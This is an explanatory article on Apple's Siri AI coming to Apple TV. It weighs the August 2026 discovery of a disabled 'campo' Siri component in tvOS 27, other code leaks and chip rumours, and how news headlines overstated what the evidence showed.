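# Siri AI on Apple TV: the August 2026 find in tvOS 27 and which boxes can run it

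## What is Siri AI, and why was Apple TV missing from its announcement?

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant, Siri. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 at its yearly Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), where it previews new software. It promised Siri AI for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro headset, but not for Apple TV. In August, the news site 9to5Mac reported a disabled Siri entry in Apple TV's unfinished software. Apple brought Siri AI to Apple TV in October and November, with a new model and an update for two older ones.

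### The box and its older Siri

Apple uses the name "Apple TV" for a streaming service, an app and a piece of hardware. The hardware is a small box that connects to a television and runs streaming apps such as Netflix, Hulu, Disney Plus and YouTube. Its operating system is called tvOS. The first box with tvOS was the Apple TV HD, released in 2015. Apple followed it with four generations of the Apple TV 4K, released in 2017, 2021, 2022 and October 2026.

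Siri has also been on the box since 2015, and viewers use it by holding down a button on the remote and speaking. Apple's user guide to the older assistant lists many requests, including opening an app, skipping forward 90 seconds, playing a song, dimming the dining room lights and asking about the weather in Vancouver. A viewer can ask who directed the film that is playing, or ask "What did she just say?" to make the box jump back ten seconds and briefly turn on subtitles. Siri can search inside some apps as well. If the request includes the word "YouTube", Apple says, Siri opens that app and enters the search there.

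These are short commands and lookups, and the older Siri offered little beyond them. In a guide from the time of tvOS 14, Apple told users that Siri on the box carries out requests and shows the results on screen, but does not talk back as it does on an iPhone. For years, viewers had to pick up the remote to use Siri, until Apple let them give commands hands-free through a HomePod, its smart speaker, according to iDrop News' *Control Your Apple TV with 'Hey Siri'*.

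### What Siri AI does, and where the work happens

Siri AI, which Apple (2026) introduced in June, can hold a conversation and answer follow-up questions. It also draws on the user's messages, emails and photos, which Apple calls personal context understanding. For example, it can find the restaurant a friend recommended in a message or the hotel confirmation number in an old email. For questions about the wider world, such as when the next solar eclipse falls, it composes an answer from current information on the web. It can also take account of what is on the screen, so someone who gets a text about a potluck dinner can ask what to bring. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them through iCloud, Apple's online storage service, so a user can start a conversation on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone.

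All this relies on Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI models and the features that use them. Apple's machine-learning researchers describe five models, which the company built with Google. Two run on the device. The smaller, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The larger, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion, which is a lot to hold in a consumer device's working memory. The device therefore keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the parts each request needs, using 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time.

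The other three models run on servers. AFM 3 Cloud is for general use, a second model creates and edits images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro is for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools.

Apple calls the server side Private Cloud Compute. It handles requests that are too heavy for the device, and Apple designed it so that nobody, including Apple, can read or keep the user's data. When Apple introduced it in 2024, it ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA processors, for the hardest tasks. Apple still controls the software there, and its devices trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved.

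Siri AI does some of its work on the device, so an internet connection alone is not enough to run it. It relies on the Spotlight index, which it uses to find things among the user's own content, and on a component called App Toolbox. Apple said in its announcement that both work entirely on the device. According to a later Apple support page, Apple Intelligence also takes up to 8 GB of storage on most supported iPhones, iPads and Macs, and up to 14 GB on those that can run the larger on-device model.

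### The supported devices and the Apple Watch rule

Apple limited Siri AI to products that support Apple Intelligence. It identified some by chip and others by model, but the table gives the oldest chip in either case.

| Device family | Models on Apple's list of 8 June 2026 | Oldest chip |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max; iPhone 16 models or later | A17 Pro |
| iPad | iPad mini (A17 Pro); other iPads with M1 or later | A17 Pro (mini), M1 (others) |
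| Mac | Macs with M1 or later; MacBook Neo | M1 (A18 Pro in the MacBook Neo) |
| Vision Pro | All models | M2 |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, SE 3, each with a capable iPhone nearby | S9 |

The larger on-device model, which supplies more expressive voices and more accurate dictation, has stricter requirements. It needs an iPhone Air, an iPhone 17 Pro, an M5 Vision Pro, or an iPad (M4 or later) or Mac (M3 or later) with at least 12 GB of memory. Siri AI still works without this model, but lacks those improvements. Apple planned to release Siri AI first as a test version in English, and to exclude iPhones and iPads in the European Union and all devices in China.

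To get Siri AI, an Apple Watch needs both a supported chip and a nearby, paired iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence. The feature reached the watch on 6 July in the third beta, or test version, of its new software, watchOS 27. MacRumors' *Siri AI Comes to Apple Watch in watchOS 27 Beta 3* (2026) reported that the nearby iPhone does the processing, which helps explain why the watch needs one. The iPhone is the paired device here, meaning a nearby iPhone or iPad with Siri AI that another Apple product relies on to offer the feature.

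Borrowed processing did not spare the watch a hardware minimum of its own. Apple left five older models without watchOS 27, and so without Siri AI: the Series 6, 7 and 8, the SE 2 and the first Ultra. (The Series 9 is missing from some early lists, including the one in MacRumors' *Apple Says New Siri is Compatible With These iPhones, iPads, and Macs* (2026). Apple had left it off a page of its own by mistake and then corrected the page, according to iDrop News' *watchOS 27 Leaves Recent Apple Watches Stuck in the Past*.)

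Several MacRumors readers asked why an old watch should be too weak for a job that the phone does. Cait Dooley, a marketing manager for Apple Watch, had partly answered this in an interview for TechRadar's *It's the most convenient way to interact with Siri*, saying the new features "work best with the processing power" of the newer watches. TechRadar took her to mean the S9 and S10 chips, but Apple would not confirm this. Her answer covered watchOS 27 as a whole, including a new hand gesture, so it doesn't establish how much of Siri AI the watch itself has to compute.

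### What Apple said about tvOS 27

Apple announced tvOS 27 at the same conference, but a keynote viewer could easily have missed it. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said "tvOS" once, in a list of all the company's operating systems (iDrop News, *Is There Anything New in tvOS 27?*, 2026). The new features appeared only in what Mayo, in *Apple announces tvOS 27 with smart downloads, new Podcasts app, more*, called a "word cloud" frame, which was shown briefly and included features for other products. Apple made preview pages for its other new systems but not for tvOS 27. Its written overview of the day, *WWDC26* (2026), lists tvOS 27 among the coming releases but describes none of its features. tvOS is also the only system Apple omits when it says which will have Apple Intelligence.

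Reporters pieced the contents together from that frame, the developer notes and Apple's May preview of accessibility features. MacRumors' *Apple Announces tvOS 27 With These New Features* (2026) listed a redesigned Podcasts app, smoother app launches, a more responsive Control Center, "smart downloads", larger text and faster connections over AirPlay, Apple's system for sending sound and video between devices. The update also included a page in Settings for AppleCare, Apple's extended warranty. Some readers remarked on how thin the list was.

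Two items did involve AI. The box can generate subtitles for videos that have none, using speech recognition that runs on the box. AppleInsider (2026) reported that this would start in English, in the United States and Canada. The other item was for home security cameras. Apple wrote in the developer notes that, with Apple Intelligence turned on in its Home app, the system would process camera recordings "on-device and through Private Cloud Compute" to describe what they show and make them searchable. Gizmodo's *Apple TVs Will Get tvOS 27 Later This Year* (2026) cautioned that this processing need not happen on an Apple TV, although the note seemed to hint at Apple Intelligence on the box.

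The caution was justified. According to Apple's later support page, this feature requires the home's owner to have an iPhone or iPad with Apple Intelligence. The Apple TV 4K supports the feature as the home hub, the device that links the cameras and other accessories in a house. Apple does not include the box in the page's list of products that have Apple Intelligence.

The features Apple made public over the summer did not include Siri AI. 9to5Mac reported that the public beta of tvOS 27 lacked it. Apple highlighted the Podcasts app, changes to the Music app and adjustable text size in its user guide to the final version.

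Apple also supported fewer boxes with tvOS 27. Its developer site gave the requirement as "Apple TV 4K (2nd generation or later)", as Cult of Mac's *Will your Apple TV run tvOS 27?* (2026) reported. Only the 2021 and 2022 models qualified at the time. Apple dropped support for the Apple TV HD and the 2017 Apple TV 4K, both of which could run tvOS 26, according to MacRumors' *tvOS 27 Drops Support for Two Apple TV Models* (2026). No earlier version of tvOS had ended support for any model, according to iDrop News. The Desk's *Apple TV operating system to end support for first models with Siri* (2026) reported that owners of the two dropped boxes keep tvOS 26 and can go on using their streaming apps, probably for some years, but will get no new features. Of the boxes people already owned, therefore, only the 2021 and 2022 models could be candidates for Siri AI.

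### The aim of "one Siri"

Apple's silence about Apple TV was at odds with the goal it described a week after the conference. David Clark, who directs software engineering for the watch, told TechRadar that the company wanted Siri to be consistent whether a person asks a question on the watch or the phone. "We really wanted to feel like it's one Siri," he said, with access to the same data everywhere.

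Clark was talking about two products and promised nothing for the Apple TV. 9to5Mac's *Apple just said the thing about Siri that we've long wanted to hear* applied his words to the whole range. The article criticized the older Siri for having different abilities on an iPhone, a watch, a HomePod, a Mac and an Apple TV, and said Siri AI would end that for anyone with compatible hardware. In June, neither the Apple TV nor the HomePod was compatible, so a household expecting "one Siri" would have had the new assistant on its phones and the old one on those two devices.

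Apple did not explain the omission in either of its two announcements on 8 June. The usual explanation in the press was that the company was waiting for new hardware. Christoffel's 9to5Mac article *tvOS 27 drops support for two Apple TV models* cited rumours of an autumn Apple TV 4K with Apple Intelligence, and suggested that Apple had little to announce because the new features might be exclusive to that unreleased box. Cult of Mac repeated a report that the hardware was ready and that Apple was holding it until the new Siri was ready too. Both accounts relied on rumour, but the new box that Apple announced on 13 October, which has Siri AI, fits them well.

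## What did 9to5Mac find in tvOS 27, and what could it show?

The find consists of one entry in a list of apps, its label and an error message. Ryan Christoffel reported it in 9to5Mac's *tvOS 27 to add Siri AI for Apple TV 4K* on 18 August 2026, while Apple was still testing tvOS 27. A day later, eWeek's *Apple TV 4K Rumors Point to A17 Pro* (2026) placed the entry in the sixth beta.

Christoffel called the find a leak, using the word loosely. He found it in software that Apple itself gives to developers, not through a source inside the company, so any developer could have repeated his steps. That makes it easier to check than most Apple rumours, which readers have to take on trust from unnamed sources.

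### The app list

Christoffel worked on a Mac running macOS 27. From Xcode, Apple's program for writing and testing software for its devices, he opened Device Hub, a tool developers use to control the devices on which they test their apps. Apple's engineers had presented it to developers in a June conference talk, *Get the most out of Device Hub* (2026). Device Hub comes with Xcode 27 but also runs on its own. A sidebar lists the devices, and the middle of the window shows the live screen of the selected device, with suitable buttons underneath (for an Apple TV, play/pause and navigation). Panels on the right show settings and information.

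Christoffel found the entry in one of those panels, Apps. Developers use it to install, remove and manage the apps on a device, and to copy or replace an app's saved data. The panel lists the software on the device, not features that Apple has promised.

Apple's *Device Hub* documentation covers both physical and simulated devices. A simulator is Mac software that imitates another Apple device, so that developers can test apps without owning that device. Christoffel compared a simulated Apple TV running tvOS 26 with one running tvOS 27, and only the list for tvOS 27 had an entry called "Siri".

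The comparison is needed because tvOS 26 already includes the older Siri, so an entry called "Siri" could have been the old assistant. If so, it should have appeared in both lists. Its absence from the tvOS 26 list makes that unlikely. Apple could in principle have changed how it lists an old component, but the entry's label makes that hard to believe.

### The label and the codename

The label, "com.apple.campo", is a bundle identifier, which "uniquely identifies a single app throughout the system", according to Apple's *bundle ID* glossary entry. Developers write it like a web address in reverse, so Apple's labels begin with "com.apple" and end with a name for the app. The identifier is a working part of the software. According to an older Apple help page, also called *bundle ID*, the system uses it to find an app's saved preferences, to locate an app that can open a given file, and to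 validate the app's signature, which is a check on where the software came from.

The last part of the label often matches the name that users see, but it doesn't have to. In Microsoft's list of these labels for administrators who manage iPhones and iPads, Podcasts is "com.apple.podcasts" and Weather is "com.apple.weather". But Wallet is "com.apple.Passbook", after the app's name until 2015, and the Watch app is "com.apple.Bridge". Users rarely see the labels, so Apple has little reason to change them, and a codename would plausibly survive in one.

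Microsoft's list also gives the older Siri's label on the iPhone and iPad as "com.apple.SiriViewService", which differs from the label of the entry in tvOS 27. The list shows that "campo" was not Apple's usual label for Siri, but it doesn't cover Apple TV, so we can't tell from it what Apple called the old assistant there.

"Campo" is meaningful only because of earlier reporting. On 21 January 2026 Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, reported that the company was turning Siri into a chatbot codenamed Campos. Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026) quotes the main passages. Gurman's sources, who asked not to be named because the plans were private, said that Campos would accept both speech and typing, and that Apple would unveil it at its June conference and release it in September.

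Gurman tied the project to iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27. Another passage, in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly replacing Siri interface with actual chatbot experience for iOS 27*, also mentions the operating systems of the iPhone, iPad and Mac. None of these passages mentions Apple TV, so anyone following the codename in January had no particular reason to look for it in tvOS.

Christoffel gave the codename as "campos", but the label in tvOS 27 has no final "s". Gurman first used "Campos" and later dropped the "s", as iDrop News' *Siri’s Next Act* points out. iClarified's *Apple to Launch Standalone Siri App and Chatbot Experience in iOS 27* (2026), which summarizes his 24 March report, uses "Campo", as does AppleInsider. The label therefore matches the later spelling letter for letter, and Christoffel made his evidence look slightly weaker than it was by quoting the earlier one.

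The more important difference between the two summaries of the March report is that iClarified applied the name Campo to the new Siri as a whole, while AppleInsider applied it to the separate Siri app. In January, MacRumors' *A Siri Chatbot is Coming in iOS 27* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that Apple was testing the chatbot as a separate app but would not offer it in that form. By March the app was back in Apple's plans, and Apple introduced it in June, as Miller reported in *Craig Federighi explains why Apple made a Siri chatbot app after all* (2026).

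If Campo is the name of the app, the tvOS entry would be a version of that app for the television. If Campo is the whole assistant, the entry could just as well be a background component that viewers never open. Christoffel wrote that Apple TV might get a dedicated Siri app, but that this was "not guaranteed" because the list includes system functions as well as apps that people use directly. The older Siri on the iPhone, for example, has a bundle identifier, and Microsoft lists it among Apple's apps, but it never had an icon to tap.

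Whichever it is, the connection with Siri AI is strong. It depends on one reporter and his unnamed sources, but Apple's June announcement confirmed the core of what they had told him, that Apple would unveil a conversational Siri with its own app at the conference. The entry in tvOS 27 also has the name "Siri" next to the label "campo", and it is hard to think of anything else that would have both.

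### The error message

Christoffel then tried to open the component, whose file name is Campo.app. Device Hub returned an error: "Denying open-application request for reason: Disabled (App ‘com.apple.campo’ is not enabled)".

The wording suggests that the system recognised the app but blocked it from starting. If the entry had been a leftover name with no software behind it, the system would probably have reported that the app was missing. The message is therefore modest evidence that tvOS 27 contained an actual component. It does not show how complete that component was, since either a nearly finished app or an empty shell could produce the same message.

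The message also doesn't include a reason for the refusal. Apple may not have finished the feature, or may have finished it but wanted to keep it hidden until an announcement. The component may also have needed something the simulator couldn't provide. Apple's *Running your app on simulated or physical devices* warns that simulators "don’t replicate the performance or features of a physical device" and may lack features tied to particular hardware. It tells developers to use a real device for those features. Christoffel did not report trying the same thing on a real Apple TV.

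Apple might also have kept such a component switched off for some time for practical reasons. A television is usually shared, whereas Siri AI draws on one person's private data. eWeek noted that Apple would have to decide how to separate the accounts and personal data of people who use the same box. The error message doesn't point to this problem in particular, but a problem like this can delay a feature that a company intends to release.

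Christoffel could not get the component to open. If it had opened and shown a screen designed for a remote control, that would have been the best evidence he could have had, and it would have left little to dispute.

### Preparation or shared code?

Christoffel concluded that the find "strongly suggests that Siri AI will debut in tvOS 27 this fall". His reasons were that the entry was new in this version and carried the codename. Both support his conclusion, but they fit a more ordinary explanation almost as well.

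Apple's operating systems share a good deal of code. According to Gurman, iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 even had the same internal codename, Rave, which Daring Fireball took as a sign that Apple's engineers regard them as one system. Suppose that Apple built Campo for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and that the component ended up in tvOS with other shared software, without any plan to use it there. The entry would still be new in tvOS 27, because Campo itself was new that year, and it would have the same label and be disabled. This explanation therefore also fits everything Christoffel saw.

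A reference inside tvOS does not always concern the Apple TV. eWeek reported that earlier betas mentioned the new Siri in the HomePod setup process. Macworld made that discovery, which Christoffel (2026) covered in June in *tvOS 27 beta code references Siri AI for HomePod, Apple TV*.

Knowing when the entry first appeared might have helped to separate the two explanations. If the component had been there since the first beta in June, it could easily have come in with the shared code, but if it first appeared in August, somebody at Apple probably added it on purpose, late in testing. Christoffel compared tvOS 27 with tvOS 26, but he didn't compare the betas of tvOS 27. eWeek mentions the sixth beta, but earlier betas may also have contained the entry.

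In August, deliberate preparation was still the more likely explanation. Christoffel had found a complete entry under a name meant for people to read, which is more than a passing mention in a file. Apple's talk of "one Siri" and the rumours of a new box also supported that explanation, and much of the confidence in it came from them rather than from the entry. Christoffel himself said he had "long assumed" that Siri AI would reach the Apple TV and HomePod in the autumn. The entry gave him good reason to be more confident, but it would only have partly persuaded someone who started out doubtful.

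The timing was the weaker part of his conclusion. Apple updates each version of tvOS for months after its first release. A disabled component could have been intended for one of those updates, and neither the label nor the error included a date.

### From "strongly suggests" to "confirmed"

The claim was firmer in the headlines than in the articles. The British technology site T3 titled its article *Siri AI "confirmed" for Apple TV after references found in tvOS 27*. The table compares T3's wording with that of the other two outlets.

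| Outlet and place | Wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 9to5Mac, headline | "tvOS 27 to add Siri AI for Apple TV 4K, per new leak" | A plain forecast, credited to a leak |
| 9to5Mac, before the details | "seemingly confirms" | Close to certain, with a hedge |
| 9to5Mac, after the details | "strongly suggests" | Probable |
| T3, headline | "confirmed", in quotation marks | Settled, apparently on someone else's word |
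| T3, summary | "suggests" | Possible or probable |
| eWeek, text | "does not confirm" | Open |

9to5Mac's headline makes its claim without a "may" or "could". Its only qualification, "per new leak", identifies the source but not how reliable it is. Christoffel was more careful in the article, where "strongly suggests" fairly describes his evidence, at least on whether Apple was working on Siri AI for the Apple TV at all.

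T3's headline is harder to defend. Quotation marks around a single word normally mean that somebody else used it, and readers here would naturally think of Apple, which had confirmed nothing. The nearest match in Christoffel's article is "seemingly confirms", from which T3 would have had to drop "seemingly". A line further down, T3 stated outright that the Apple TV 4K "will get Siri AI". The summary then went back to "suggests", and the article said 9to5Mac "claims to have found" the reference. Anyone who read to the end would have got roughly the right idea, but many people see only the headline.

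eWeek was the most cautious of the three. Because the component was disabled, it argued, its presence did not confirm that Siri AI would ship on the Apple TV. It still saw the entry as a sign that Apple was "laying groundwork" for Siri on the platform. That is a slightly lower estimate than Christoffel's, and it suits the evidence well.

None of this coverage added a second observation. T3 credited 9to5Mac, and eWeek referred to "reporting on the code discovery". The stories on three sites in two days all relied on one journalist's look at one list.

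### The question of existing boxes

Owners of an Apple TV 4K could not tell from the find whether their box would get the new assistant. Apple makes one version of tvOS for several models, so a component can be present on all of them and work on only some. The simulator could not narrow this down, since it runs on the Mac and does not reproduce the abilities of a particular box. For the same reason, it matters little that Christoffel didn't specify which Apple TV model he had simulated.

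The error contained no further details, so he wrote that "we don't know" whether any of the new features would reach existing hardware.

That remark is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same article. There, Christoffel repeated his explanation for Apple's silence, that Siri AI would come in the autumn but only to an unreleased box, and wrote that the new evidence "seemingly confirms that". The evidence did support an autumn release. It had no bearing on whether Siri AI would be exclusive to the new box, as his later remark concedes. He finished by calling it a "safe bet" that Apple would use Siri AI to promote a new Apple TV 4K, which could be true whether or not the older boxes got it too.

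T3 asked the same question in its headline, "will it work on current boxes?", and leaned towards no. It based this on the age of the chip in the box then on sale, not on the entry in Device Hub.

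## What other signs of Siri AI appeared in Apple's software?

The Siri entry that Christoffel reported in August 2026 was one of several signs of Apple's plans. Between August 2025 and October 2026, people who search Apple's software for unannounced products found references to new chips, Apple Intelligence and Siri AI. Most pointed to a new Apple TV 4K, but one, a menu in the iPhone's Home app, appeared for boxes that people already owned.

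### An A17 Pro chip in August 2025

Aaron Perris, who searches Apple's code for MacRumors, made the earliest find, ten months before Apple announced Siri AI. On 13 August 2025, MacRumors' *New Apple TV Coming Later This Year With A17 Pro Chip* reported, based on Apple's code, that the next box would have an A17 Pro instead of the older A15 Bionic in the model then on sale. As heise online's *Processor leaks* noted, Perris did not say which Apple software he had searched, so outsiders could not repeat his steps as they could with Christoffel's find.

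The Apple TV was one item in a long list. iDrop News' *Apple Leaks 2025–26 Product Roadmap* (2025) has a table of nine products from the same find, including a HomePod mini with an S9 chip and a Vision Pro with an M5. Gurman wrote in his newsletter that the list broadly matched his reporting, according to the Ukrainian site ITC.ua. But heise online warned that a product's appearance in code doesn't mean Apple will soon sell it, because Apple sometimes leaves a reference in by mistake and deletes it from a later version.

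The find was relevant to AI because it involved the A17 Pro, the oldest iPhone chip that supports Apple Intelligence, though it contained nothing about Siri. AppleInsider drew the connection at the time but added that it wasn't clear what Apple would do with so much extra power in a television box. AI features were a plausible answer, but the code was evidence only that Apple was working on a box that could run them, not that the boxes people already owned could.

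MacRumors expected the new model before the end of 2025, but it didn't come. Christoffel later attributed the postponement to delays in Siri AI.

### Siri AI in the HomePod setup code

Filipe Espósito, writing for Macworld, found the first direct reference to the new assistant in June 2026. He examined the first two betas of tvOS 27, which Apple released on 8 and 22 June, according to iThinkDifferent's *tvOS 27 Beta 2 Code Confirms Siri AI Is Coming* (2026). The first beta contained references to Apple Intelligence. The second had new HomePod setup code, which referred to what he described as "Apple's next-generation Siri experience powered by Apple Intelligence". He could not tell from the code how the features would work, but he concluded that Apple was preparing both tvOS and the HomePod's software for Siri AI.

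Macworld considered whether this was only code shared with the iPhone. It acknowledged the sharing but reported that "most of the code related to Apple Intelligence wasn't present" in tvOS 26, according to a passage quoted by Larsen (2026) in *Til al snak om Apple TV*, a Danish forum thread.

That comparison is stronger evidence than the similar one Christoffel made in August, because Apple Intelligence had been on the iPhone since 2024, whereas Campo was new in 2026. If Apple Intelligence had reached tvOS only through shared code, most of it should already have been in tvOS 26. Apple evidently changed something in 2026, but the change may not have been Siri AI for the television, since the new descriptions of security camera recordings also rely on Apple Intelligence.

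Macworld also found references in the betas to the N1, Apple's own Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip. Until then, such references had appeared only in iOS, because only recent iPhones and iPads had the chip. No Apple TV or HomePod then on sale contained an N1, so Macworld reasonably inferred that the code related to new hardware.

MacTrast's *tvOS 27 Beta Code Indicates Siri AI Is Coming to HomePod* went further, treating the N1 as a reason to think owners would have to buy a new device to get Apple Intelligence. That doesn't follow, because a wireless chip does not run AI models, and Apple could put an N1 in its next box and still bring Siri AI to the old ones. MacDailyNews' *tvOS 27 beta leaks strong evidence* (2026) reached the same conclusion for a better reason, which is that the existing boxes have an older chip and less memory.

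### Why HomePod code turns up in tvOS

tvOS contains instructions for setting up a speaker because the HomePod's software has been based on tvOS since version 13.4, which Apple released in March 2020. Espósito, then at 9to5Mac, also discovered this and described it in the site's *HomePod now runs on tvOS, here’s what that could mean*. Before that, the speaker ran a version of iOS. The change was smaller than it sounds, because tvOS is itself a variant of iOS, as is the Apple Watch's system, according to MacRumors' *HomePod Operating System Now Based on tvOS Instead of iOS* (2020). Apple adapts each variant to its device.

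The Loop's *HomePod now runs on tvOS* (2020) quotes Espósito on some reasons why tvOS suited the HomePod better than iOS. Apple designed iOS to manage power on devices with a battery, whereas the HomePod and Apple TV are always plugged in. Both also act as home hubs.

The two systems were still very close in 2026. Apple gives every compiled version of its software a build number, and iClarified's *Apple Seeds Second Betas of tvOS 27, visionOS 27, and HomePod Software* (2026) lists the same one, 24J5305f, for the second betas of tvOS 27 and HomePod Software 27. The Vision Pro beta released that day had a different number.

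This limits what Espósito's find can show about the Apple TV. Code for setting up a HomePod is mainly evidence about the HomePod. iThinkDifferent expected a third product, a smart home display that Apple later named HomeView, to run a version of tvOS as well. Apple could have written the Siri AI and N1 references for any of the three. Milan (2026), in *Siri AI on HomePod and Apple TV*, saw this as a strength because a discovery in tvOS might affect a whole family of products, but it also makes the find weaker evidence about any one of them. MacTrast acknowledged that only one of the two platforms might get the new features.

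iThinkDifferent's headline left no room for that doubt. It used the word "confirms" and named both products, where Espósito had written "suggests". The same doubt applies to the Siri entry that Christoffel found two months later, since Apple could have intended that component for the speaker or the display.

### The Apple Intelligence Report menu

Apple Home Authority, an X account that follows Apple's smart home products, found the next sign in the iOS 27 beta. The iPhone's Home app, which controls household devices, had gained an "Apple Intelligence Report" menu for the Apple TV and HomePod. The iPhone's own menu of that name lets the owner export a log of the requests the phone has sent to Private Cloud Compute. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 reveals Apple TV 4K, HomePod may get powerful new features* covered the discovery on 26 August 2026.

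According to the article, the menu appeared only if the phone had iOS 27 and the Apple TV or HomePod was running the beta of its own new software. In August, only the 2021 and 2022 Apple TVs could run the tvOS beta, because Apple had not yet released its new Apple TV. The HomePod beta ran on every existing HomePod, as 9to5Mac had reported in July. Anyone outside Apple who saw the menu therefore saw it for a device that was already on sale.

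The menu suggested that existing boxes would soon have some AI activity to report, and Apple may well have built it for that purpose. But the Home app may have checked only which software the box was running, not which model it was. In that case, a menu that Apple intended for the next Apple TV would have appeared for the old ones too. The need for the beta fits either explanation, so it doesn't show which is right.

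The camera feature offers an explanation that doesn't involve Siri AI. In June, Gizmodo spotted developer notes that described camera recordings going through Private Cloud Compute. If a home hub helps send them, a log of those requests would make sense for exactly the two products in the menu, since the Apple TV and the HomePod are both home hubs. But rumours also linked both products to Siri AI, so this is only a possibility. A log entry would have shown which feature produced it, but the article mentions none.

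9to5Mac called the menu "a strong hint" that Apple Intelligence was coming to Apple's home devices, probably in the autumn and dependent on new hardware. Christoffel wrote that some kind of AI support for existing devices was possible but "seems less likely". He gave no reason, but he had argued since June that Siri AI would arrive with a box Apple had not yet released, and that view probably influenced how he read the menu.

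In the top comment under the article, reader Jason Moriarty questioned the assumption behind this view, arguing that a HomePod doesn't need to process requests itself and should always use a nearby device's processing power. Apple had already announced this approach for the Apple Watch. If it could work for a speaker, it could presumably work for a television box with a faster chip.

Levytam (2026) reported in *Apple Releases tvOS 27.2.1 With Siri AI Alongside HomePod 27.2.1* that the mid-November update brought Siri AI to older Apple TV 4K models, which 9to5Mac had thought less likely. This doesn't prove that the menu was an early sign of Siri AI, because the camera feature could still explain it. The menu was also a poor guide to timing, since it had covered HomePods since August, but Levytam noted that even the new HomePod mini 2 had yet to receive Siri AI in November. Still, the menu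 gave owners of existing boxes more reason for hope than any other find that summer, and 9to5Mac was a little too dismissive of it.

### The AppleTV18,1 identifier

In September, Perris also reported a reference to an unreleased model, "AppleTV18,1". MacRumors' *Next Apple TV's Chip Revealed in Latest Leak* took this to mean an A19 or A19 Pro chip. Brecher (2026) wrote in *Leak*, a Notebookcheck article dated 8 September, that the reference was in the tvOS 27 beta, but MacRumors mentioned only "Apple's code".

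The label is a model identifier, which Apple's software uses to tell hardware models apart. It consists of a product family and two numbers and does not name a chip. Perris inferred the chip from the first number. Christoffel explained in *New Apple TV 4K will be more powerful upgrade than we thought* that "18,1" resembles the identifiers of the iPhone 17 line, in which some models have the A19 and others the A19 Pro.

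Earlier identifiers supported this inference. The 2022 box, AppleTV14,1, has an A15, and the iPhone 13 models, which have the same generation of chip, also have identifiers that begin with 14. The A17 Pro first appeared in the iPhone 15 Pro, which is iPhone16,1, so a box with that chip should have been AppleTV16,1. The new identifier was therefore a poor match for the A17 Pro, but it could not show whether the chip was an A19 or an A19 Pro.

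Building on its first inference, MacRumors also estimated the memory at 8 GB for the A19 or 12 GB for the A19 Pro, compared with 4 GB in the 2022 model. Apple's larger on-device model needs 12 GB on an iPad or Mac. Christoffel wondered whether Apple would choose the A19 Pro for that reason, and hoped it would not launch a box that lacked some of the AI features. Brecher warned that Apple might use a trimmed version of the chip, as it did in the 2022 box, whose A15 has five processor cores instead of the usual six.

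### Two finds, two chips

Perris had now linked the same unreleased product to two different chips in 13 months. The second find proved right on 13 October, when Apple announced the fourth-generation box with an A19, the less powerful of the two candidates.

The first find may have been accurate at the time. Apple most likely changed its plans while the box was on hold for Siri AI. In August 2025 the A19 had not yet appeared in any product, and the A17 Pro was an established chip that Apple was still making for the iPad mini. The A17 Pro would have been a natural choice for a box due that autumn, but by the autumn of 2026 it would have been three years old.

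On 19 August 2026, before the second find, MacRumors' *Next Apple TV Rumored to Have Five New Features, Including Siri AI* (2026) repeated the A17 Pro claim, but added that after a four-year wait Apple might use an A18 Pro or A19 Pro instead. Some readers mocked the hedge, but it turned out to be sensible, even if Apple chose neither of those two chips.

Another product on the 2025 list seems to have changed in the same way. Perris had found an A19 Pro for the next iPad mini, but in September 2026 MacRumors reported that Apple's images of the device pointed to an A20 Pro. The Vision Pro did get the M5 he had listed. The 2025 code seems to reflect Apple's plans that summer, which then changed for the products that took longest to arrive. Apple has not explained the change, and the A17 Pro may instead have belonged to a test device that Apple never meant to sell.

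It is unclear when Apple switched from the A17 Pro to the A19. MacTrast reported in early June 2026 that the new box had been ready "for months". If that is true, Apple had probably chosen the A19 by the spring, and the A17 Pro claim was already out of date when iThinkDifferent repeated it in June and eWeek in August. The error matters little for Siri AI, because both chips support Apple Intelligence.

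### The tvOS 27.2 betas

The later finds came shortly before Apple's announcement. On 25 September Perris found an image file that Apple had labelled "Apple TV 4K (4th generation)". According to AppleInsider's *New Apple TV 4K leak confirms a very familiar form factor* (2026), the box in the image looked just like the old one. The label left little doubt that a new model was coming, but a picture of the outside could not show whether it would run Siri AI.

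The code of tvOS 27.2, an update Apple was then testing, revealed more about this. On 5 October, AppleInsider's *Siri AI & Smart Replies coming to Apple TV 4K* (2026) reported references to Apple's foundation models, the AI models behind Apple Intelligence, and to Smart Replies, suggested answers to messages. A day later, Chawake's *tvOS 27.2 beta hints at Siri AI coming to new Apple TV* (2026) described an Apple Intelligence setting in the third beta. That beta also contained a new Siri framework for messaging (a framework is a package of code that several programs can use). The two articles may well describe parts of the same work.

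The setting is the strongest of these signs. Apple has little reason to write one unless it expects someone to turn the feature on or off, so it suggests a later stage of work than a reference in setup code. It also weakens the idea that all the Siri AI references in tvOS were there for the HomePod, which has no screen to show a settings page. The HomeView does have a screen, so some doubt remained about which product the setting was for.

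Both outlets connected the code with the next Apple TV. The setting and the framework were not evidence that Siri AI would be exclusive to that model, since the existing boxes also used tvOS 27. Apple did briefly treat the new model separately in early November, when it released a build of tvOS 27.2 for that box alone, ten days before the launch. In *Apple ships new tvOS 27.2 build for upcoming Apple TV 4K*, Chawake (2026) thought this build might switch Siri AI on.

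## Why did most reports expect that a new box would be needed?

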